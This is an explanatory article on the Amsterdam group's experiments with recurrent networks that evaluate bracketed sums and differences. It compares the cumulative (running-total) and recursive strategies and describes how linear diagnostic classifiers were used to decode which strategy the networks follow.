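# Cumulative versus recursive strategies in recurrent networks trained on arithmetic expressions

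## The arithmetic task and the networks trained on it

Between 2016 and 2020, Sara Veldhoen, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema of the University of Amsterdam published experiments on small neural networks that evaluate bracketed sums and differences, such as ( 5 - ( 2 + 3 ) ). These recurrent networks processed each expression one symbol at a time, from left to right, and produced a single number at the end. The better ones stayed fairly accurate even on expressions longer than any in their training data.

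That accuracy does not show how the networks got their answers, because two different procedures give the right answer to every expression. One works out each bracket separately and stores unfinished results until the bracket closes. The other keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. The two differ in what they hold in memory. Just after the 2 in ( 5 - ( 2 + 3 ) ), the first procedure has a current value of 2 and a stored 5, while the second has a running total of 3. The Amsterdam group examined their networks' internal states to find out which of the two procedures, if either, the networks had learned.

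### The arithmetic language

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) defines the small artificial language used in the task. Its 25 words are the 21 whole numbers from -10 to 10, the operators plus and minus, and the two brackets. A negative number such as -3 counts as one word. An expression is either a single number or two expressions joined by plus or minus inside a pair of brackets. Because every operator has its own brackets, no rule is needed about which operation goes first. The meaning of an expression is its numerical value.

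Each set of expressions is named for how many numbers its expressions contain. L1 is the set of single numbers. For any larger k, Lk contains every expression ( a op b ) in which op is plus or minus and a and b together contain k numbers. For example, an L5 expression can join an L2 expression to an L3 expression, or an L1 to an L4.

| Set | Example | Value | Symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | -3 | -3 | 1 |
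| L2 | ( 5 + 3 ) | 8 | 5 |
| L3 | ( ( 2 - -3 ) - 6 ) | -1 | 9 |
| L3 | ( 2 - ( -3 - 6 ) ) | 11 | 9 |
| L4 | ( ( ( -2 - 7 ) + 8 ) + -10 ) | -11 | 13 |

The suffixes L and R mark the two extreme shapes. L9L contains the nine-number expressions that nest entirely on the left, as the L4 example does, and L9R contains those that nest entirely on the right.

The two L3 examples contain the same numbers and operators in the same order, but the difference in brackets changes the value from -1 to 11. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, attribute this dependence on structure to subtraction being non-commutative (a - b differs from b - a). However, the values differ here because subtraction is also non-associative, since the order of the numbers stays the same. A network that ignores the brackets will get many such expressions wrong.

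Hupkes and colleagues used arithmetic to study whether neural networks can compute the meaning of phrases built out of smaller phrases, a question long debated in linguistics and cognitive science. Earlier theoretical work had shown that recurrent networks can in principle compute anything a computer can, and that hand-built ones can process some nested languages. Hupkes and colleagues object that these constructions need unrealistically precise numbers, and that the existence of a solution doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

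Real sentences are poorly suited to testing whether a network processes hierarchical structure, because they contain ambiguity and idiom, and their meanings don't reduce to a single number that a researcher can check. Hupkes (2020) adds in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* that results on real sentences are hard to interpret whether a network does well or badly. A network may succeed by using a shallow cue that ignores structure, while a poor result shows only that this particular trained network failed. An arithmetic expression, by contrast, has one exact value. A researcher can also write out a candidate procedure for reaching that value and compute what the procedure would have in memory after every symbol, which the decoding experiments require.

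### Recurrent networks and gates

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one symbol to the next. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the current symbol, using the same weights every time. Whatever the network retains of the expression so far has to be in what it carries forward. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, introduced the plainest version, the simple recurrent network or SRN:

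$$\mathbf{h}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{U}\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the vector representing the symbol at step $t$, $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ is the previous hidden state, $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{U}$ are matrices of learned weights, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a vector of learned constants. The function tanh maps every entry to a value between -1 and 1.

An SRN overwrites its whole state at every symbol, so it has difficulty retaining information. In ( 4 - ( ( 1 + 6 ) + 3 ) ), for example, the 3 directly follows a plus sign but is subtracted, because of a minus sign eight symbols earlier. An SRN could in principle carry that minus forward. But training passes an error signal backwards through the steps, and in an SRN the signal usually shrinks at each step until it is too weak for the network to learn much about distant symbols.

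Gates are the standard remedy. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and multiplies, entry by entry, with another vector. A 0 blocks an entry and a 1 lets it through. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) introduced the first widely used gated network, the LSTM. In the version that Hupkes uses, the network has a second vector, the memory cell, alongside the hidden state. A forget gate sets how much of the old cell is kept, an input gate sets how much new content is added to it, and an output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state.

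Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler design, later known as the gated recurrent unit or GRU. It has two gates and no separate memory cell. Hupkes and colleagues write it as four equations:

$$\mathbf{r}_t = \sigma(\mathbf{U}_r\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{W}_r\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{b}_r)$$

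$$\mathbf{z}_t = \sigma(\mathbf{U}_z\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + \mathbf{W}_z\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{b}_z)$$

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t = \tanh(\mathbf{U}_h(\mathbf{h}_{t-1} \odot \mathbf{r}_t) + \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{b}_h)$$

$$\mathbf{h}_t = (1 - \mathbf{z}_t) \odot \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t + \mathbf{z}_t \odot \mathbf{h}_{t-1}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Each gate has its own weight matrices and constants, marked by the subscripts $r$ and $z$. The reset gate $\mathbf{r}_t$ sets how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate state $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_t$. When it is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current symbol, as if the expression were starting over. The update gate $\mathbf{z}_t$ then mixes the old state with the candidate. A unit whose update gate stays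 at 1 keeps its value indefinitely, while one whose gate stays at 0.9 retains about a third of its original value after ten steps. With the reset gate at 1 and the update gate at 0, the equations reduce to those of the SRN.

Each unit has its own pair of gates, so some units can hold a value over many symbols while others react to the current one. The mixing step also gives the error signal a path back through time that avoids repeated squashing, which Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, consider perhaps the more important benefit. They also point out that an LSTM sets how much to keep and how much to add separately, so its memory cell can grow as content accumulates, while a GRU ties the two together. A GRU gives up the same share of its old state as it takes in of the new, and its state stays between -1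 and 1.

A high $\mathbf{z}_t$ means "keep the old state" in the equations above, but "take the new one" in the 2016 paper and in Hupkes's dissertation. This difference is only a relabelling. The dissertation also applies the reset gate after multiplying by $\mathbf{U}_h$ instead of before, a variant that performed equally well in preliminary experiments by Chung and colleagues.

### Training

The training set had 15,000 expressions with randomly generated bracket structures, 3,000 each from L1, L2, L4, L5 and L7. L1 has only 21 possible expressions and L2 only 882, so those samples must contain many repeats. L7 has about 15 trillion, so a network cannot do well on it just by memorising.

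The network received each of the 25 words as a vector of two numbers, an embedding, which started out random and changed during training along with everything else. The hidden state had 15 units. After the last symbol, a linear output layer took a weighted sum of those 15 values, added a constant, and gave the result as the network's answer. Training then adjusted all the weights to reduce the squared difference between that answer and the correct value. (The optimiser was Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 24 expressions.)

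The network got feedback only on its final answer, not on intermediate values such as a running total or the value of a bracketed part. It also did not get a parse, meaning a diagram of which parts of the expression belong together. It received brackets as ordinary symbols and had to learn what they do from the answers alone. Brackets also make the input much longer. An L9 expression has 17 numbers and operators, and its brackets bring the total to 33 symbols.

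The group also trained tree-shaped networks, called TreeRNNs, for comparison. Unlike the left-to-right networks, these are given the parse. A TreeRNN combines the vectors for two subexpressions and an operator into one vector and repeats this up the tree, so its architecture forces it to work bracket by bracket. The architecture of a left-to-right network doesn't determine which procedure it follows.

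Hupkes reports on 20 instances each of the SRN, the GRU and the LSTM. Instances of the same architecture differ in their random starting weights and their sample of training expressions. All were tested on L1 through L9. The training data left out L3 and L6, which fall between the training lengths, and L8 and L9, which are longer than any of them. The GRUs and LSTMs handled the unseen lengths, while the SRNs did much worse.

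The gates probably account for most of that gap, but the networks also differed in their number of parameters. With 15 units and two-dimensional embeddings, the recurrent part of an SRN has 270 adjustable parameters by the equations above, against 810 for a GRU and 1,080 for an LSTM. When Chung and colleagues compared the same kinds of network on music, they evened out the parameter counts by giving the ungated network 100 units, the GRU 46 and the LSTM 36. A larger SRN might have done somewhat better on the arithmetic.

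### How large is a large error?

The 2016 and 2018 papers measure performance by mean squared error, the average over the test expressions of the squared difference between the network's answer and the correct one. An error of 25 means answers are typically off by about 5. Whether that is good depends on how much the correct answers vary, and they vary more for longer expressions.

A useful yardstick is a network that has learned nothing and always gives the average answer. Suppose the numbers in an expression are independent draws, with each value from -10 to 10 equally likely. One such number has mean 0 and variance

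$$\frac{21^2 - 1}{12} \approx 36.7.$$

Removing the brackets turns any expression in the language into a sum in which each number has a plus or minus sign. For example, ( 2 - ( -3 - 6 ) ) becomes 2 + 3 + 6. Flipping a number's sign doesn't change its variance, and the variances of independent numbers add up, so the value of an expression with $n$ numbers has mean 0 and variance of about $36.7n$. Always answering 0 therefore gives a mean squared error of about 110 on L3 and 330 on L9. On L9, this means the guess is typically off by about 18.

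A network can easily beat this baseline without learning how expressions are structured. For example, a network that ignores brackets and applies each operator to the number right after it gets every left-branching L3 expression right. On right-branching ones, such as ( 2 - ( -3 - 6 ) ), it gives the last number the wrong sign whenever the first operator is a minus, which is half the time. If both shapes are equally common, its mean squared error is 36.7, a third of the guessing baseline. An error well below $36.7n$ therefore shows that a network has learned something, but not that it has learned what brackets do.

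The dissertation uses mean absolute error, the average size of the errors without squaring, so its figures aren't directly comparable to those of the earlier papers. Always answering 0 on L9 gives a mean absolute error between 14 and 15.

### The publications

Hupkes credits the arithmetic language to Veldhoen's master's thesis, *Semantic Adequacy of Compositional Distributed Representations*. Veldhoen defended it in Amsterdam on 30 October 2015, according to *Master of AI defense, Sara Veldhoen* (2015), a notice from the university's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. The 2016 paper followed at a workshop of the NIPS machine learning conference in Barcelona that December. It covers the SRN, the GRU and the TreeRNN, and gives results only for the best network of each kind. A longer version went online in November 2017, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published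 it in 2018. Later work usually cites this version, which reports averages over many trained SRNs and GRUs as well as results for the best ones. Hupkes's dissertation of June 2020 adds the LSTM and a refined hypothesis about what the networks compute. Veldhoen and colleagues called the running-total procedure the "incremental strategy" in 2016, but it has been called the "cumulative strategy" since 2017.

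## The cumulative and recursive strategies, step by step

Both procedures read an expression once, from left to right, and carry out a small step for each symbol. Each keeps a current result, which starts at 0, and a current mode, which is either plus or minus and starts at plus. Each also needs a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first taken out. Stacks suit brackets because the last bracket to open is the first to close. The listings below condense the ones in Hupkes's dissertation.

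### The recursive strategy

The recursive strategy evaluates each bracketed expression separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the current result and mode and starts again from 0. At the closing bracket, it retrieves both and combines the stored result with the result from inside the brackets.

```
result = 0, mode = +, both stacks empty
for each symbol:
    "("     push mode and result onto their stacks
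            result = 0, mode = +
    ")"     pop mode and previous result
            result = previous result (mode) result
    "+"     mode = +
    "-"     mode = -
    number  result = result (mode) number
return result
```

Here "result (mode) number" means result + number if the mode is plus and result - number if it is minus. The result is the value so far of the innermost open bracket, called the bracket value. The mode is usually the last operator inside that bracket.

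The recursive listing that Veldhoen and colleagues printed in 2016 doesn't reset the mode at an opening bracket, so it gets ( 5 - ( 7 + 2 ) ) wrong. The minus before the inner bracket still applies when the 7 arrives, so the procedure computes 0 - 7 = -7, then -7 + 2 = -5, and finally 5 - (-5) = 10 instead of -4. It applies the minus to the 7 twice, once when the 7 arrives and again when the inner bracket closes. Hupkes and colleagues corrected the listing in the version they put online in November 2017, and the correction is also in later versions. The error in the printed listing doesn't show that the 2016 experiments used wrong values.

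Computer science students learn a similar procedure, an algorithm by Edsger Dijkstra that uses one stack for numbers and one for operators. Sedgewick and Wayne's *Evaluate.java* is a short program for it that also handles multiplication, division and square roots. The program ignores opening brackets, pushes each number and operator onto the appropriate stack, and does arithmetic only when a bracket closes. Emory University's *Evaluating Infix Expressions* works through the example ( 1 + ( ( 2 + 3 ) * ( 4 * 5 ) ) ). Just before the first of the three final brackets, the number stack holds 1, 5, 4 and 5, with the last two numbers not yet multiplied.

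Hupkes's recursive strategy and Dijkstra's algorithm both work bracket by bracket, but Hupkes's does its arithmetic earlier. On reading the 3 in ( 2 - 3 ), it immediately computes -1, whereas Dijkstra's algorithm stores 2 and 3 separately until the bracket closes. The decoding experiments compare networks with Hupkes's version, so a poor match with its bracket values wouldn't rule out every procedure that works bracket by bracket.

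### The cumulative strategy

The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and never starts again from 0. Each number goes straight into the total, and brackets and operators affect only the mode.

```
result = 0, mode = +, mode stack empty
for each symbol:
    "("     push mode
    ")"     pop mode
    "+"     do nothing
    "-"     switch mode to its opposite
    number  result = result (mode) number
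return result
```

A minus sets the mode to minus in the recursive strategy, but reverses the current mode in the cumulative strategy. In the cumulative strategy, a minus inside a subtracted bracket therefore turns the mode back to plus. The cumulative mode takes every earlier minus into account and determines whether the next number is added to or subtracted from the running total. Hupkes and colleagues decode only this mode from their networks, and "mode" without qualification means the cumulative mode.

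To see that the procedure is always right, suppose that it starts on some part of an expression with running total $T$ and mode $s$, where $s$ is +1 or -1. The claim is that it finishes that part with total $T + s \cdot v$, where $v$ is the value of the part, and with mode $s$ again. For a single number this is clear from the listing. For a bracket ( a op b ):

1. The opening bracket stores $s$.
2. The procedure handles $a$ in mode $s$, which brings the total to $T + sa$ and leaves the mode at $s$.
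3. A plus leaves the mode alone, and a minus turns it into $-s$.
4. The procedure handles $b$ in that mode, which brings the total to $T + s(a + b)$ or $T + s(a - b)$.
5. The closing bracket restores $s$.

So if the claim holds for $a$ and $b$, it holds for the bracket that contains them, and repeating this step extends it to the whole expression. Since $T$ starts at 0 and $s$ at $+1$, the final total is the expression's value.

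Step 3 works only if each bracket has exactly one operator. Given ( 5 - 3 - 2 ), which the arithmetic language doesn't allow, the cumulative listing would switch its mode twice and return 4, while the recursive listing would return the correct answer, 0.

### A worked example

Hupkes illustrates both strategies with ( 5 - ( ( 2 - 3 ) + 7 ) ), whose value is -1. The table shows the contents of memory after each of the expression's 13 symbols. The stacks grow to the right, so the rightmost item is the next one removed.

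| Step | Symbol | Bracket value | Recursive mode | Stored results | Stored modes (recursive) | Running total | Cumulative mode | Stored modes (cumulative) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | ( | 0 | + | 0 | + | 0 | + | + |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | + | 0 | + | 5 | + | + |
| 3 | - | 5 | - | 0 | + | 5 | - | + |
| 4 | ( | 0 | + | 0, 5 | + - | 5 | - | + - |
| 5 | ( | 0 | + | 0, 5, 0 | + - + | 5 | - | + - - |
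| 6 | 2 | 2 | + | 0, 5, 0 | + - + | 3 | - | + - - |
| 7 | - | 2 | - | 0, 5, 0 | + - + | 3 | + | + - - |
| 8 | 3 | -1 | - | 0, 5, 0 | + - + | 6 | + | + - - |
| 9 | ) | -1 | + | 0, 5 | + - | 6 | - | + - |
| 10 | + | -1 | + | 0, 5 | + - | 6 | - | + - |
| 11 | 7 | 6 | + | 0, 5 | + - | -1 | - | + - |
| 12 | ) | -1 | - | 0 | + | -1 | - | + |
| 13 | ) | -1 | + | empty | empty | -1 | + | empty |

At step 8, after the 3, the recursive strategy has computed 2 - 3, so its bracket value is -1, and it has stored the 5 for later. The cumulative strategy has already computed 5 - 2 + 3, so its running total is 6. It adds the 3 because the minus after the 5 and the minus after the 2 cancel.

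In the cumulative strategy, the plus at step 10 leaves the mode at minus, so the procedure subtracts the 7 that comes right after it. The recursive strategy adds the 7 at step 11 and subtracts the whole bracket at step 12.

### Why a running total is enough

The cumulative shortcut exists because subtracting a bracket is the same as reversing the sign of everything inside it:

$$a - (b + c) = a - b - c, \qquad a - (b - c) = a - b + c.$$

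This is why removing the brackets always leaves a plain signed sum. Every minus reverses the signs in its right operand, the number or bracket that comes after it, and two reversals cancel. If $m_i$ is the number of minus operators that have the number $x_i$ somewhere in their right operand, the value of an expression with $n$ numbers is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (-1)^{m_i} x_i.$$

A number counts as positive if $m_i$ is even and negative if $m_i$ is odd. In the worked example, the 5 is not in the right operand of any minus, so it stays positive. The 2 and the 7 are each in the right operand of the first minus only, so they become negative. The 3 is in the right operand of both minuses, so it is positive. The sum is 5 - 2 + 3 - 7 = -1.

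*Associative spectra of binary operations* (Csákány and Waldhauser, 2011) studies the same pattern in expressions that contain only subtraction. It defines the right depth of a number as how many brackets have that number in their right operand, which equals $m_i$ for these expressions. It proves that every way of bracketing a chain of subtractions amounts to $x_1 - x_2 \pm x_3 \pm \cdots \pm x_n$, and that every choice of the remaining signs occurs. For nine numbers, there are 1,430 ways to place the brackets but only $2^7 = 128$ different sums. For example, ( a - ( b - ( c - d ) ) ) and ( ( a - ( b - c ) ) - d ) both equal a - b + c - d. The d is in three right operands in the first expression and one in the second, and both counts are odd.

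The brackets matter this little because the multiplier is -1. *Modular Catalan Numbers* (Hein and Huang, 2015) studies operations of the form $a * b = \omega a + b$, where $k$ is the smallest positive power for which $\omega^k = 1$. With $\omega = -1$ and $k = 2$, the operation is $b - a$, which is subtraction with the operands swapped. Each number in a bracketed expression is multiplied by $\omega$ once for every left operand that contains it, so only the remainder of that count after division by $k$ matters. With $k = 3$, the 1,430 bracketings of nine numbers give 750 different results, compared with 128 for $k = 2$. A running total with $k = 3$ would have to distinguish three multipliers, whereas for plus and minus it needs only two signs.

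The arithmetic language also has pluses, which don't reverse any signs. The first number is always positive, and each of the other eight numbers in an L9 expression can have either sign, so there are $2^8 = 256$ sign patterns. Brackets and operators together can be arranged in 1,430 × 256 = 366,080 ways. A procedure that gets the signs right doesn't need to identify which of these arrangements it was given.

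The order of reading also matters. A minus affects only what comes after it, so when the procedure reaches a number, it has already read every minus that affects that number's sign. It can therefore add the number to the total or subtract it immediately.

The cumulative strategy would fail on expressions with multiplication. In ( 5 + ( ( 3 + 4 ) * 2 ) ), which equals 19, the running total after the 4 is 12. The multiplication should double only the 7, but the 5 has already been added to it. Changing the rule for the mode would not help. In ( 6 + ( ( 2 + 4 ) * 2 ) ), which equals 18, the running total after the 4 is also 12, the stored signs are also all plus, and the remaining symbols are the same. A procedure that stores only the total and the signs must therefore give both expressions the same answer, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

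The recursive strategy avoids this difficulty because its bracket value is 7 in one case and 6 in the other. Its listing would need only one extra line, to set the mode to "times". The recursive strategy is therefore a general way to evaluate bracketed expressions, unlike the cumulative strategy, which is a shortcut for this language.

### What each strategy has to store

Both strategies require storing signs. Hupkes's example is the pair ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ) and ( 8 + ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ), which differ only in the operator after the 8. Rewritten without brackets, the first is 8 - 5 + 7 + 2 = 12 and the second is 8 + 5 - 7 - 2 = 4. The final 2 comes right after a minus in both original expressions, but it is added in the first and subtracted in the second because its sign also depends on the much earlier operator after the 8.

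The expressions ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ) and ( -2 + ( ( 5 + 7 ) - 2 ) ) show that the cumulative strategy needs a stack. After the 7, both have a running total of 10 and a mode of plus, and the remaining symbols are identical, but the answers are 12 and 8. When the next bracket closes, the mode must return to minus in the first expression and stay at plus in the second. The current total and mode are the same in both, so the procedure must have stored the earlier sign. The previous pair doesn't quite show this, because its modes already differ when the 7 arrives.

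Both strategies store modes, but only the recursive strategy also stores intermediate results. At step 8 of the worked example, the recursive strategy has stored three results (0, 5 and 0) and three modes, while the cumulative strategy has stored only three modes. Veldhoen and colleagues described the cumulative strategy as less demanding for this reason in 2016.

The gap grows with the depth of nesting on the right. Just after the last number of an L9R expression, such as ( a - ( b - ( c - ... ) ) ), eight brackets are open. The recursive strategy then has seven numbers stored, plus the initial 0, while the cumulative strategy has combined all the numbers into one total. A stored mode has two possible values, while a stored result can be any of the 21 numbers in the language, or a larger value if it comes from a finished bracket.

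The number of stored signs can overstate how much the cumulative strategy needs to remember. In a fully right-branching expression, no bracket closes until the last number has arrived, so the signs that the procedure retrieves never affect the answer. In a fully left-branching expression, all the brackets open at the very start, and every stored sign is a plus. The stored signs do real work in mixed shapes such as ( 8 - ( ( 5 - 7 ) - 2 ) ), where a bracket closes inside a part that is being subtracted and more numbers follow. (Hupkes also considers a shorter stack that the procedure uses only after a minus, which the refined hypothesis takes up.)

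The recursive strategy's memory contains enough to work out the running total, which is the answer that would result if every open bracket closed immediately. After the 3 in the worked example, that is 5 - (-1) = 6. The cumulative strategy's memory doesn't contain enough to work out what the recursive strategy stores. For example, the beginning `( 6 - ( ( 3 - 3` also leaves a running total of 6 with the same mode and the same stored signs, but its bracket value is 0 instead of -1. If the same symbols follow both beginnings, the two expressions end with the same value, so the extra detail in the recursive strategy's memory doesn't affect the answer.

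Hupkes and colleagues expect the two strategies to respond differently to noise in memory and to deep nesting. They don't work this out in detail, but the worked example gives an idea. Suppose a stored minus comes back as a plus. If this happens to the recursive strategy at step 12, it adds the value of the bracket it has just finished, 6, to the stored 5 instead of subtracting it, and the answer is 11. If it happens to the cumulative strategy at step 9, the error affects only numbers it has yet to read. The 2 and the 3 are already correctly included in the total, but the 7 gets the wrong sign and the answer is 13.

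### Where the strategies can be told apart

On fully left-branching expressions, the two strategies have the same result and the same mode at every step. For ( ( 2 - -3 ) - 6 ), both go through the results 0, 0, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, -1, -1 and the modes +, +, +, -, -, +, -, -, +. All the opening brackets come before the first number, so the recursive strategy stores only zeros and pluses. At each closing bracket it adds the current result to 0, which changes nothing. The mode is also plus before each operator, so setting it to minus and reversing it have the same effect.

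The strategies diverge when a bracket opens as a right operand, meaning the operand after an operator. The recursive strategy then resets to 0, while the cumulative strategy continues from its total. They agree again once no such bracket is open. In the worked example, the second bracket opens at step 4 and closes at step 12. The strategies' results and modes both differ at every step from 4 to 11 and match at the other five.

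A correlation coefficient gives a rough measure of how different the two result sequences are. It is 1 when two sequences rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Leaving out the starting value of 0 that both share, let $x$ stand for the 13 bracket values and $y$ for the 13 running totals in the table. Then

$$r = \frac{13\sum xy - \sum x \sum y}{\sqrt{\left(13\sum x^2 - (\sum x)^2\right)\left(13\sum y^2 - (\sum y)^2\right)}} = \frac{13 \cdot 40 - 15 \cdot 41}{\sqrt{(13 \cdot 99 - 15^2)(13 \cdot 229 - 41^2)}} \approx -0.08.$$

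On this expression, a decoder that followed one sequence closely would follow the other poorly. The correlation between the two sequences varies widely with the shape of the expression and the numbers in it. For ( 2 - ( -3 - 6 ) ), where the bracket values are 0, 2, 2, 0, -3, -3, -9, 11, 11 and the running totals are 0, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 11, 11, 11, the correlation is about 0.27. For any left-branching expression whose results vary, it is exactly 1.

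Short expressions can't separate the strategies either. The strategies coincide on L1 and L2, which made up two fifths of the training data, because these expressions have at most one pair of brackets and so never have a bracketed right operand. From L3 onwards, other shapes are possible, and only one of the 1,430 ways to bracket nine numbers is fully left-branching. Testing which strategy a network resembles therefore requires longer expressions with some nesting on the right.

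## Training decoders on each strategy's intermediate values

The hidden state of these networks is a list of 15 numbers, called units, none of them labeled "running total" or "mode". To find out whether a network keeps track of such a quantity, a researcher can watch individual units or train a second model to recover the quantity from all of them at once. Hupkes and colleagues did both, but relied mainly on the second approach, which they called diagnostic classification.

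### Watching single units

Hupkes and colleagues plotted the 15 units of their best GRU while it processed three expressions, and printed the cumulative mode next to each symbol. The first and twelfth units changed sharply whenever the mode went from plus to minus. Andrej Karpathy and colleagues had made similar plots for a language model in 2015 and found, for example, units that tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks.

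This weakly suggested that the network computes the mode, but it covered only three expressions, and comparing such plots for thousands is impractical. The first unit has a negative weight in the output layer, while the twelfth contributes little to the output. The last unit seemed to respond to minus signs too, but also to have other functions.

The group also counted how often each gate was almost fully open or closed (above 0.9 or below 0.1). Some update gates were much of the time near the extreme where a unit keeps its old value, so those units can serve as memory, though the counts don't show what they store. Several reset gates were often near 0, where a unit's candidate value barely depends on what came before.

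This kind of inspection also misses anything the network spreads over several units. Suppose a network stored the running total as the difference between two units, and both units also rose and fell with the number of open brackets. Neither unit would look like a running total in a plot, but subtracting one from the other would recover it exactly. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) discusses the arithmetic experiments as a case of this. Decades of work on neural networks in cognitive science give reason to expect distributed representations, and a decoder that reads all the units together can detect them.

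### Diagnostic classification

The method has five steps:

1. Train the network on the arithmetic task, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on a set of expressions and record its hidden state after every symbol.
3. Work out what value a strategy predicts after each of those symbols.
4. Fit a simple model, the diagnostic classifier or decoder, that predicts this value from the hidden state.
5. Measure how closely the decoder's predictions match the strategy's values.

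Veldhoen and colleagues illustrate the third step with ( 5 - ( 2 + 3 ) ). Its nine symbols give nine hidden states, and each hidden state gets one target per decoder:

| Symbol | ( | 5 | - | ( | 2 | + | 3 | ) | ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bracket value | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative mode | + | + | - | - | - | - | - | - | + |

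For a numerical target, a linear decoder computes

$$\hat{y}_t = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_t + b,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the hidden state after symbol $t$, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of 15 weights and $b$ is a constant. For the mode, which has only two values, a linear decoder answers plus or minus depending on which side of a threshold the weighted sum falls. Either way it has just 16 adjustable numbers, and these stay the same for every symbol of every expression. The decoder doesn't see the symbols or their positions, so it can't apply one rule inside brackets and another outside them. Whatever it needs has to be in the hidden state already.

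Hupkes and colleagues reason that if a network computes or keeps track of some quantity, a decoder should be able to extract it from the network's states. They take high decoder accuracy as a sign that the network computes the quantity, and low accuracy as a sign that the hidden state doesn't represent it. Neither conclusion follows from accuracy alone. A decoder may extract information that the network doesn't use, or miss information that another type of decoder might find.

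The three Amsterdam researchers came up with the name in a brainstorming session. According to Hupkes, several other groups independently proposed similar techniques at around the same time, and the decoders are also called probing classifiers, or probes. The method is still in use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, applied it to a Transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) that they had trained to find a given digit of a number written in another base. They took their targets from the intermediate steps of the formula for that digit, much as the Amsterdam group took theirs from the two strategies. They also ran their decoders on untrained networks, tried to predict the targets from the raw inputs, and intervened on the network, none of which the Amsterdam group did in its comparison of the two strategies.

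### Why the decoder is linear

A decoder that is too powerful could do the arithmetic itself. A perfectly recursive network never computes the running total, but a flexible decoder could learn to compute it from the bracket value and the stored results and signs in the network's memory. The experimenter would then decode both strategies' values from a network that follows only one of them.

A linear decoder can't do this if the network keeps the bracket value and the stored sign in separate units. It would have to add the bracket value when the sign is plus and subtract it when the sign is minus, but its weights are fixed. Veldhoen and colleagues chose a linear decoder so that it would read out what is there and leave any complex computation to the network.

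Hupkes and colleagues also argue that it is reasonable to expect results the network has computed to be in linear form in the hidden state, because the output layer is linear and takes its input directly from that state. This reasoning doesn't apply to the gates, whose values affect the answer only after a multiplication and a squashing function. A decoder for the gates might therefore need to be non-linear, and such a decoder could pick up features that the network never uses. For the 2020 dissertation, Hupkes trained decoders on the gates of the best GRU, and these decoders recovered the running total very poorly. This is unsurprising, because a gate controls how much information a unit keeps or takes in, which doesn't obviously require the total.

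A linear decoder misses information that isn't encoded linearly. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found an example in language models solving word problems in written steps. Linear decoders did poorly at recovering the correct result of each step, while three other kinds of decoder, one of them a small neural network, reached accuracies between 80% and 90% in the best layers. So a linear decoder's low score for the bracket value wouldn't prove that an arithmetic network lacks that value.

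Comparing two hypotheses is somewhat safer than relying on a single score. The decoders for the running total and the bracket value have the same form and read the same hidden states, so a difference between their scores can't come from one decoder being more powerful than the other. Hupkes recommends such comparisons to address doubts about how much a decoder computes on its own. One target could still be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the network's strategy.

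### The three decoders

The group trained one decoder for the running total, one for the bracket value and one for the cumulative mode.

The recursive strategy also has its own mode, but Hupkes and colleagues did not train a decoder for it. In a short version of the work from July 2018, they write that the mode "plays no role in the recursive strategy", which is true only of the cumulative mode. They therefore tested the network for two of the cumulative strategy's values but only one of the recursive strategy's, so a good score for the cumulative mode can't be compared with a score for the recursive mode.

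They also didn't decode the contents of either strategy's stack. This gap is more serious for the recursive strategy, because it differs from the cumulative strategy in storing unfinished results, and a decoder could have looked directly for the most recent one. For the cumulative strategy, Hupkes's later decoders for minus scope come close to testing for the stored signs.

A decoder can only test for quantities that someone has thought of. As Zednik points out, the investigator needs a detailed idea of which programs the network might be running before using the method. If the arithmetic networks used a third procedure, the decoders would show at most that the networks' memory resembles one strategy's values more than the other's.

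### Scores for the best GRU

The running total was much easier to decode than the bracket value. Across 5,000 L9 expressions, Veldhoen and colleagues found a correlation (Pearson's r) of 0.95 between the decoded and correct running totals, and 0.52 for the bracket values. If these figures pool all steps of all expressions, the decoded running totals account for about 90% of the variation in the correct ones, and the decoded bracket values for about 27%.

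Correlation ignores scale, so a decoder whose predictions were always half the correct value would still get an r of 1. The group also compared mean squared errors, which do penalise such mistakes, and the decoders did better on the running total by that measure too.

The two strategies' values often coincide, so a decoder could get a middling score like 0.52 on the bracket value by reading out something close to the running total. The score is therefore not necessarily a sign of partial recursion.

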